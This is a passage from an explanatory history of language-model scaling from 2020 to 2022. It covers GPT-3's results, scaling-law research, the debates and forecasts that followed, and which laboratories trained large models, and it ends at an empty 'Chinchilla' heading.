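On TriviaQA, GPT-3 narrowly beat a system that could search 21 million documents and had been fine-tuned for the task. It also improved on several of GPT-2's poor results. GPT-2 had correctly answered about 4 percent of one set of factual questions, while GPT-3 answered 14.6 percent without examples and 29.9 percent with them. GPT-2 had scored 5 on BLEU in English-to-French translation, while GPT-3 scored 25.2 without examples and 32.6 with them. The best specially trained systems reached 45.6. Both size and training data contributed to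 the improvement in translation, since OpenAI had filtered foreign text out of GPT-2's training data but left it in GPT-3's, where it made up 7 percent of the words.

Brown and colleagues also had about 80 people per model judge whether short news articles were written by a human or a machine. Participants were right 86 percent of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52 percent of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

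Other tasks hardly improved. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, although the researchers tried several wordings. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33 percent. GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on its three rounds, which people wrote to be difficult for language models. All the smaller versions scored at chance. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word.

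Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text. They suspected GPT-3's design, because it processes text only from left to right, and models that process it in both directions did better on such tasks. If they were right, making GPT-3 larger might not help much. On the third round of ANLI, though, the largest model had just begun to rise above chance, much as GPT-3 had suddenly become good at three-digit sums. In 2020 nobody could tell from the scores which tasks needed a new design and which needed only a larger model.

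### Images, video and mathematics

In October Henighan and colleagues extended the measurements to images, video, captioned pictures and mathematical problems. They used transformers throughout and changed few settings. In most of these domains they could measure the floor on the loss, and the loss above it fell as a power law. Ten times the compute cut this excess loss by about 21 percent for small colour images, 28 percent for video and 32 percent for mathematics. Language improved more slowly, at about 10 percent. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain, which surprised the researchers.

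The domains were simple. The main images were at most 32 pixels across, and the video collection totaled about 100 hours. Models with around a billion parameters came close to predicting images 8 pixels across as well as possible.

One experiment gave direct evidence on whether lower loss brings useful abilities. Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict images pixel by pixel and fine-tuned them to name the object in a photograph. As the models grew, their errors in naming objects kept falling along a power law, even after their prediction loss had come close to its floor. The last small improvements in prediction apparently brought much of what the models needed to recognise objects. This was encouraging for language models too, although it came from one task on very small pictures.

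The mathematics results were less encouraging. The models trained on problems up to a certain difficulty and then attempted harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. A large and a small model with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder ones.

### What a careful reader could infer by the end of 2020

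Researchers had good reason to expect the loss to keep falling for another step or two, because the trend had held over a very wide range and then again at a much larger scale. Several participants in the discussion recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) were optimistic that the trend would continue well beyond GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had already used more than a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to contradict each other, a point they had described in January as "many orders of magnitude away". Someone planning a run a hundred times larger than GPT-3 therefore could not simply extrapolate from the earlier results.

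It was also reasonable to expect larger models to be more useful. Average scores on dozens of tests rose with model size, which answered much of Kaplan and colleagues' doubt about whether lower loss would help with real tasks. But the scaling laws could not be used to predict the score on a particular task. A company could expect progress in translation, but had little basis for expecting the same in checking whether two contracts agreed.

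The case for products was much weaker. Brown and colleagues suggested uses such as completing code, correcting grammar and improving search results, but they tested what the model could do, not whether anyone would pay for it. GPT-3 still contradicted itself and became incoherent in longer passages. It was also expensive to run, since it needed more than 100 times as much computation per token as GPT-2. The scaling-law paper's training advice added to this problem by favouring large models without accounting for the cost of using them. Brown and colleagues proposed training smaller models to imitate the large one, which nobody had tried at this scale.

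"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, said that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another approach. It listed several options, including learning the training objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

The papers gave investors little assurance about who would keep the profits. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, the sizes of all eight models, the mix of training data and many of the settings, so a rival with enough money could attempt the same thing. Money was not the only obstacle, however. One participant in the 2021 discussion compared training such a model to a large particle-physics experiment, which needs many people with different skills. The need for both money and skilled staff suggested that the market would have a few large competitors, though they might not be profitable.

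### Whether the extrapolation had a principled basis

In 2020 there was hardly any theory to explain the scaling curves. Henighan and colleagues cited one proposal, that the exponent depends on how many independent ways the data can vary, with more variety meaning slower improvement. Nobody had derived the exponents for language from this proposal or any other theory. People who extrapolated the curves were relying on the trend having held so far.

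Researchers have since developed several explanations for the power law, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reviews. A popular one is that models inherit it from the data. Word frequencies in a large body of text also follow a power law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. A related idea is that a model learns many separate skills whose importance follows a power law. As the model grows, it learns rarer skills, and each reduces the average loss by less. Mathematicians can prove versions of the inheritance argument for simple models, but these differ greatly from a transformer predicting text.

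Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss follows a power law only when the training data contains one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point at random. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law, yet the loss fell as a power law. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

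A program can learn sequences this simple by counting how often each point follows another. The error in such counts shrinks in proportion to 1/D, which gives a data exponent of 1. Barkeshli and colleagues measured about 0.75, so their transformers gained less from extra data than simple counting would. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.095 for language, much too far below 1 for the counting argument to explain their curve.

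The experiment makes the shape of OpenAI's curves less surprising, and less likely to be an accident of one dataset. It helps much less with predicting how far the curves would continue. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on progressively simpler imitations of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, so a laboratory still has to measure it for its own data. They also found that leaving out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, can make an exponent look less than half its true size. A curve with a larger exponent and a floor can fit the same measurements and then level off much sooner.

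The extrapolation was a reasonable induction with little theory to support it, and even the 2026 work does not provide a formula for where the curve for language should end. Models trained on random sequences from a meaningless network also improved about as regularly as models trained on English, which is a reason not to read too much into a smooth curve.

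## 2020 to 2022: what researchers and forecasters expected

GPT-3 started a public argument about what even larger models would do. Few participants doubted that the loss would keep falling for a while. They disagreed about how much ability a lower loss would bring and how soon the cost would become too high.

### The case for continued gains

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the fullest case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020 and has since revised. He asks what a model has to learn to predict text well, and measures its progress in bits per character, where lower is better. A program that has learned nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The program's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits.

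After that the gains are small but important. Branwen estimates that choosing between "he" and "she" at random when a woman's name comes earlier in the sentence raises a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and thinks a good model falls short of a person on things like causes, common sense and what the characters in a story know, so it would have to learn them to close the gap.

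Branwen admits that this argument feels "too much like a magic trick". It shows that a model with a low enough loss would be very capable, but not that anyone could train one. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity memorising facts. GPT-3 persuaded him, because scaling that cost a few million dollars had given it abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

Branwen then extended the curve to a thousand times GPT-3's compute, where the loss would fall from 1.73 to 1.24, or by 28 percent. He thought that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, and asked what another fall of about 30 percent would bring. But he had mixed units, since his figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, whereas 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In matching units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about 25 percent, though the two figures come from different texts. The correction helps his case, because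 it makes the projected fall about as large as the one that had impressed him. However, the projection assumes that the curve holds far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to conflict with each other. Branwen also wrote that he didn't know which abilities the further fall would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made the financial case for building much larger models in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a post from July 2020. He defined an overhang as a period in which people could build a far more powerful system but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on capital investment, so any of them could afford $1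 billion for a model a hundred times larger. He thought GPT-3 would trigger such projects within months.

Jones considered the obstacles. A model a thousand times larger might need 10 trillion tokens, but the world's books alone contain more words than that. Using it might cost $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with paying a person. He also saw that if many companies trained such models, competition would push profits towards zero, since nobody can patent a trained model. He doubted this would matter while there was so much human work to replace. This doubt is the weakest part of his argument, because a huge market doesn't stop companies from undercutting one another.

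Nine months later Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'". The hundredfold projects had not come, and he wrote that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. He still believed there was enough money and hardware for such projects. He had wrongly assumed that others would react to GPT-3 as he had, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to change career because of it. Branwen agreed with him about almost everything else but had expected few organisations to change course. In late October 2020 Branwen noted that no new model had come near GPT-3, or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG.

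### Doubts about ability

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a Tumblr bot using a series of increasingly large models, accepted most of the enthusiasts' argument. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist grants that loss will keep falling, perhaps to its lowest possible value, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. The post disputes how quickly models would become more intelligent as compute increased, arguing that the scaling laws matter a great deal if a noticeable gain takes ten times the compute, but not at all if the multiple has a hundred zeros.

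Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. On most tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, so the abilities hardly needed GPT-3's size. This is a good objection to treating the scores as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker objection to GPT-3 as a product, because BERT needed a separate round of training on labelled examples for each task, and many customers have no such examples.

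It was also unclear what the few-shot scores measured. A few dozen pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, so the examples in a translation prompt probably just show which task to do to a model that can already translate. Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, supported this. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it never attempted a translation and produced, say, another French phrase. A larger model's higher score might therefore reflect better translation or better recognition of the task.

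nostalgebraist's other evidence was experience. The bot went from 774 million parameters to 6.1 billion in three steps, and each improvement was almost too small to notice. Larger models wrote sensibly for longer, but when they failed, they failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing, and the text then turns into a cheerful film review.

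Even so, nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal" and to automate a great deal of routine language work, so someone who agreed with the post could still have invested in OpenAI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had more basic doubts about GPT-3's usefulness. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they gave it short everyday scenes to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, tries to smell it and drinks it. GPT-3 added that the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but little about the world they describe.

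Their article includes a partial reply from Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the tests for them and compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character. On that view, GPT-3 may have been continuing a story, since a scene that dwells on a drink nobody can smell could easily be the start of a poisoning. More generally, nostalgebraist argued that prompts tend to underestimate what a model can do, because part of predicting human writing is predicting human mistakes. A few bad answers therefore can't show that a model lacks an ability, though they do show that a customer could not rely on getting good ones.

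In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't, even in principle, learn what words mean, because it never connects them to things. They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, adds that readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust fluent text that has no meaning behind it.

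Branwen's essay suggests that because people constantly write about sticks and bears, a model can better predict what they write next if it captures how sticks and bears behave. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on definitions. Bender and Koller also reported that GPT-2 failed at simple sums written out in words, but by the time they presented the paper, GPT-3 was getting most three-digit sums right. Even if GPT-3 still did not understand numbers, it could do most of these sums, so an investor could not use a lack of understanding to predict what a larger model would be unable to do.

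### Whether the money would run out

Even if the scaling curves held, someone had to pay for the computing power. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers and compared the systems' scores with the computing power used. On ImageNet, compute grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute (2⁹), with a 95 percent interval from about 130 to 15,000 times. Most of the extra compute came from running more machines for longer, so costs rose almost as fast as compute. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress through ever more compute was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

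Kaplan and colleagues had found an even worse rate for language, where halving the loss took about a million times the compute, and recommended larger models anyway. The two papers roughly agree on how much compute an improvement takes. They disagree about how useful a small improvement is, which neither paper measured. GPT-3 could do far more than GPT-2, though its loss was only about a quarter lower.

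Branwen replied that researchers were comparing GPT-3 with the usual machine learning budgets, when they should have compared it with what governments and large companies spend on major projects. He was right that there was room to spend more, but that room was limited. If costs grew as fast as compute had in the 2010s, roughly tenfold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $5 million to Jones's $1 billion in a little over two years. Better algorithms would help somewhat. For ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic improvement was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, though they weren't sure this applied to the best systems.

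Thompson and colleagues were right that the pace of the 2010s had to slow. In 2020, however, a run about two hundred times as expensive as GPT-3's was still possible, and a slowdown after that would not have erased the gains. The argument remained common. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) repeats it, citing an estimate that a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet would take 100,000 times more computing.

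### Forecasts for mathematics and exams

Professional forecasters, unlike most people in this argument, gave numbers that anyone could check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the first year's results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
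|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | School, college and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters gave a 90 percent interval for each of four questions. The results for MATH and MMLU were above their intervals, and the other two were inside. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about one in twenty.

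MATH was the bigger surprise. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, but assumed they were right. He recalled in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. The best score was 94.8 percent at the start of 2025, when the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) came due on the forecasting site Metaculus.

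The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and the website limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which had no such limit. In its forecast for 2026, 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile, and the field reached that score four years before that.

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk that December, Steinhardt (2022) asked what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss. Underestimating scaling doesn't quite explain it. The record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google made Minerva from PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3.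 PaLM by itself scored 8.8 percent on MATH, below the forecast. Fine-tuning on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised this to 33.6 percent, and taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised it to 50.3 percent.

Size still mattered: without the voting, a version with 8 billion parameters and the same fine-tuning scored 14.1 percent, less than half the largest version's score. But a forecaster with a perfect scaling law for base models would have missed the result by about 40 points. The forecasters had mostly underestimated how much researchers could get out of an existing large model. The MMLU record also depended on more than size. DeepMind's Chinchilla set it with fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters but more than four times as many training tokens.

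Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI forecasting questions that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A cautious forecaster in August 2021 could well have lowered the MATH forecast slightly because of that record.

### What language researchers believed

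The best evidence about researchers comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and received 480 complete responses. The paper analysed the 327 from people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of all such authors. Respondents were mostly American (58 percent) and mostly academics (73 percent), and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

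Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree. This was the largest gap between predicted and actual answers in the survey.

The statement that 17 percent agreed with covers any important problem and rules out new techniques, so a researcher could reject it and still expect a model ten times larger to be useful and very profitable. Other answers were more favourable. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 82 percent expected industry to produce the most-cited research of the next ten years. Fifty-one percent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some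 non-trivial sense, with Americans agreeing about twice as often as Europeans (61 and 31 percent).

About 72 percent of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale, and half expected that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Two years after GPT-3, strong belief in scaling was a minority position among the people who knew language models best. An investor who asked a few professors for advice would probably have heard considerable scepticism.

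Researchers wrongly guessed that nearly half their colleagues were committed to scaling, and outsiders may have thought so too. Those outsiders could then have dismissed scaling as a fashion, or assumed that plenty of other people were already acting on it. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models did not reflect what most of the field believed.

### Why the loss curve did not settle it

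Nobody in these years knew how to turn a predicted loss into a predicted score. Ganguli and colleagues give examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic of scores rising abruptly as models grew. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. Google's program-writing models improved very little during a hundredfold increase in size up to 68 billion parameters, when they solved 6 percent of a set of problems. At 138 billion, they solved 13 percent.

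Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. One example was WiC, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause. PaLM also reads from left to right, but it used about eight times as much training compute and scored above chance. This was evidence that scale helped, though nobody could have predicted the improvement from GPT-3's results.

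Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. When they scored GPT models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

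The effect is the same as with the three digits of a sum, but it gets much stronger as answers get longer. For an answer of n tokens, the probability of getting every token right is

p(answer) = exp(−n × L)

where L is the average loss on the tokens of that answer. Now suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the chance of a wrong token by a factor of about 3.2.

| Compute | Each token right | 10-token answer right | 100-token answer right |
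|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single tokens rises by less than ten points from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model gets the long answers right about once in 38,000 attempts, while the largest gets them right nine times in ten. On a test of a thousand questions with long answers, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero.

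In a comment on nostalgebraist's post in 2021, janus used the same calculation to argue that small, steady gains would suddenly make long tasks practical. The calculation explains much of their disagreement. nostalgebraist noticed slightly fewer mistakes per page in the bot's output (second column), while janus was thinking about tasks that a single mistake would ruin (last column).

Researchers can sometimes predict that models will gain an ability by looking at their probabilities as well as their final answers. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of American presidents and checked which names each model rated most likely to come next. The smaller models were bad at ranking the right name first, but they often ranked it in their top ten.

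Schaeffer and colleagues explained many jumps after the fact. A laboratory in 2021 could not have used their explanation to predict when the next jump would come, because L in the formula is the loss on one kind of answer, and scaling laws predict the average loss over all kinds of text. Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring explanation and pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single token. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that one reason those scores are hard to predict is that they depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

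Later studies had mixed results in predicting test scores from scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reported more success with models trained for the study. When the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, a simple power law described accuracy on several popular tests for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The findings are compatible, because a laboratory that controls its own training runs can forecast some scores quite well, while an outsider comparing other people's published models usually can't.

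People who forecast abilities directly still make errors in both directions. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 it evaluated had overestimated progress, although people who publish striking predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low by early March.

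## 2020 to 2022: which laboratories trained large models, and how they divided the compute

For fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody published a language model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. About a dozen then appeared within a year, according to a list of training runs kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Some of their developers were betting that the scaling trend would continue, and others were repeating a result that OpenAI had already shown. Nearly all of the models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, as DeepMind demonstrated in March 2022.

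### The largest published runs

The dates and compute figures in this table come from Epoch AI. The parameter and token counts for GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and Chinchilla come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla. The remaining counts come from the models' developers.

| Model and developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²³ operations) |
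|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | October 2021 | 245 | 180 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.8 |
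| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 25 |
| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's estimates for OPT-175B and Yuan 1.0 are about a third higher than 6 × N × D. DeepMind put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, a little below Epoch AI's figure. Sources disagree most about LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it was trained on 168 billion tokens, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 674 billion.

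PaLM used eight times the compute of GPT-3. At the chip speed and rental price behind the $4.4 million estimate for GPT-3, training PaLM would have cost about $35 million. Google used newer chips of its own design, so it probably paid less. Prices kept falling, and Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that by the end of 2023 a training run of 10²³ operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

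Publication dates do not reliably show when a laboratory decided to spend on a large model. OpenAI did not publish a larger language model than GPT-3 until late 2022, but it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not announce it until the following March. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight times PaLM's and nearly seventy times GPT-3's.

### OpenAI's supercomputer and the founding of Anthropic

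In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's exclusive use. At the speed assumed in the cost estimate, that many GPUs would have finished training GPT-3 in about 12 days.

A laboratory with a few million dollars could not quickly have trained a model the size of GPT-3. It also needed thousands of chips with fast connections between them, engineers who could keep them all working on one model, and permission to use them for a single experiment. The number of chips required soon fell. Epoch AI lists 1,024 for OPT-175B and 384 for BLOOM, although both runs used more compute than GPT-3. Their developers had newer chips and could run them for longer.

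Several people who had made GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The founders included Tom Brown, the first of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, and Dario Amodei, who had led the research. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, also went to Anthropic, as did Jack Clark and other GPT-3 authors, including Benjamin Mann, Tom Henighan and Amanda Askell.

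Amodei has since said that the founders who left OpenAI shared two beliefs: that models would keep getting better with more compute, and that scaling was not enough without work to make the models safe. So doubt about scaling was not their reason for leaving. After the split, two companies had people who knew how to forecast and carry out a training run of this size.

Anthropic began as a research group that trained models for experiments on their behaviour and safety, and it did not release its Claude assistant until March 2023. Epoch AI lists none of Anthropic's earlier models and has no compute estimate for the first Claude. A ranking of laboratories by published compute would therefore put Anthropic last, although it was one of the groups most convinced of scaling laws.

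### Did Google and DeepMind disbelieve?

Google researchers had invented the transformer, and Google designed its own chips and could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. Its parent company also owned DeepMind. In 2020 Gwern Branwen argued that Google had not made such a model because neither Google Brain, its main AI research group, nor DeepMind believed in scaling the way that Amodei and some others at OpenAI did. In his view, Google Brain preferred work it could soon use in products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence out of many separately invented parts, with the brain as a guide. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind and would probably have lost to it by following the same plan, so it bet on the simpler idea of scaling.

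If Branwen meant that these groups would not pay for large amounts of compute, the record is against him. Rahman and colleagues date the first two models above 10²³ operations to 2017. Both were DeepMind programs for playing Go, and they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, used about 1.1 × 10²³ in 2019, according to Epoch AI. (Branwen knew this. He thought DeepMind would pay for scale once it had a method that worked for a particular problem.)

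Google Brain also used a lot of compute on a language model, but it trained a small one for longer rather than building a large one. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, it published Meena, a chatbot that took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, more than a third of GPT-3's total. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. By the usual formula, that much compute is enough to train a model of this size on about 7 trillion tokens, so Google must have shown it the same text many times. Meena therefore saw about 2,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

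After Meena, no Google run in Epoch AI's list used as much compute until September 2021. Meanwhile, Google Brain was building models with very large parameter counts that use only some of their parameters for each token. Its Switch model had 1.7 trillion parameters by Hoffmann and colleagues' count, but took only about a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train. A group that builds such a model clearly thinks size matters, but hopes to increase it without a proportional increase in compute.

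(The date when Google overtook GPT-3 is uncertain. Epoch AI gives LaMDA 3.6 × 10²³ operations, but gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ for FLAN, which Google made by fine-tuning a model of the same size.)

The evidence fits a narrower version of Branwen's claim much better. Before GPT-3, neither DeepMind nor Google Brain seems to have thought that one very large, general language model was the best use of its chips. Seeing GPT-3 work was enough to overcome whatever doubts they had. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Branwen himself described both groups as prioritising scaling. He judged that DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly, given when it had apparently started work on Gopher, and Google Brain a little more slowly. Both would probably have held out longer if they had been convinced that scaling was a dead end.

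How Google allocated its chips may have mattered as much as anyone's beliefs about scaling. Meena, Switch, LaMDA and several other large Google runs from these years each used exactly 1,024 chips, the number in one full unit of the hardware Google then had. Larger runs were possible, since DeepMind used 4,096 chips for Gopher and Google later used 6,144 for PaLM. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before joining Google, recalled in a 2024 interview that researchers at Google Brain each received credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their own work. A few people who were certain about scaling could therefore use only their own share of the compute, while at OpenAI they could direct most of the company's. Luan's recollection and the chip counts are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

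Google also had more to lose from an embarrassing product. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. In 2022 Branwen expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. ChatGPT changed the companies' minds, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction. Fear of bad publicity explains why Google kept its models private better than it explains why Google did not train large ones. But it must have lowered the expected return on a large training run, since Google could not count on selling the result. DeepMind had hardly any products to protect, so this explanation hardly applies to it.

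Research culture is harder to separate from belief. Researchers at a laboratory that rewards new methods may sincerely regard a larger copy of an old model as uninteresting. Branwen recalled that many readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, because the model was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for what looked like moderate gains in test scores. Someone at Google who shared this reaction would have had no reason to ask for the chips.

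### Leading and copying

A laboratory that trained a model like GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022 took a much smaller risk than OpenAI had, because it could read about GPT-3's abilities and try the model before spending anything.

Some laboratories chose parameter counts close to GPT-3's. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, chose 178 billion, Meta chose 175 billion, and BigScience, an international group of researchers, chose 176 billion. Each trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly more. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes the experiments used to plan BLOOM, BigScience's model. The experiments started from GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's training settings, then compared alternatives using models with 1.3 billion parameters.

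These laboratories had good reasons to repeat the work on GPT-3 even without a strong view about still larger models. Outsiders could pay to use GPT-3 but could not inspect or modify it. Meta gave researchers OPT-175B itself, and Rahman and colleagues identify it as the first model trained with more than 10²³ operations whose parameters people could download. GPT-3's training text was 93 percent English, so a company could expect to do better in its own language with the same method. In South Korea, Naver trained HyperCLOVA, which had 204 billion parameters, and several Chinese organisations trained models for Chinese.

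Some of the other laboratories did more than copy OpenAI. Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory used about 10²⁴ operations for ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021, three times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. With PaLM, Google went well beyond anything OpenAI had published. Microsoft and Nvidia gave Megatron-Turing NLG three times GPT-3's parameters but trained it on slightly less text. The model used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and scored 76.6 percent on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. GPT-3 had scored 76.2 percent, so the added scale apparently improved performance very little, at least on that test.

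A sceptic could have taken this as a sign that the trend was ending. DeepMind found a better explanation.

### Chinchilla

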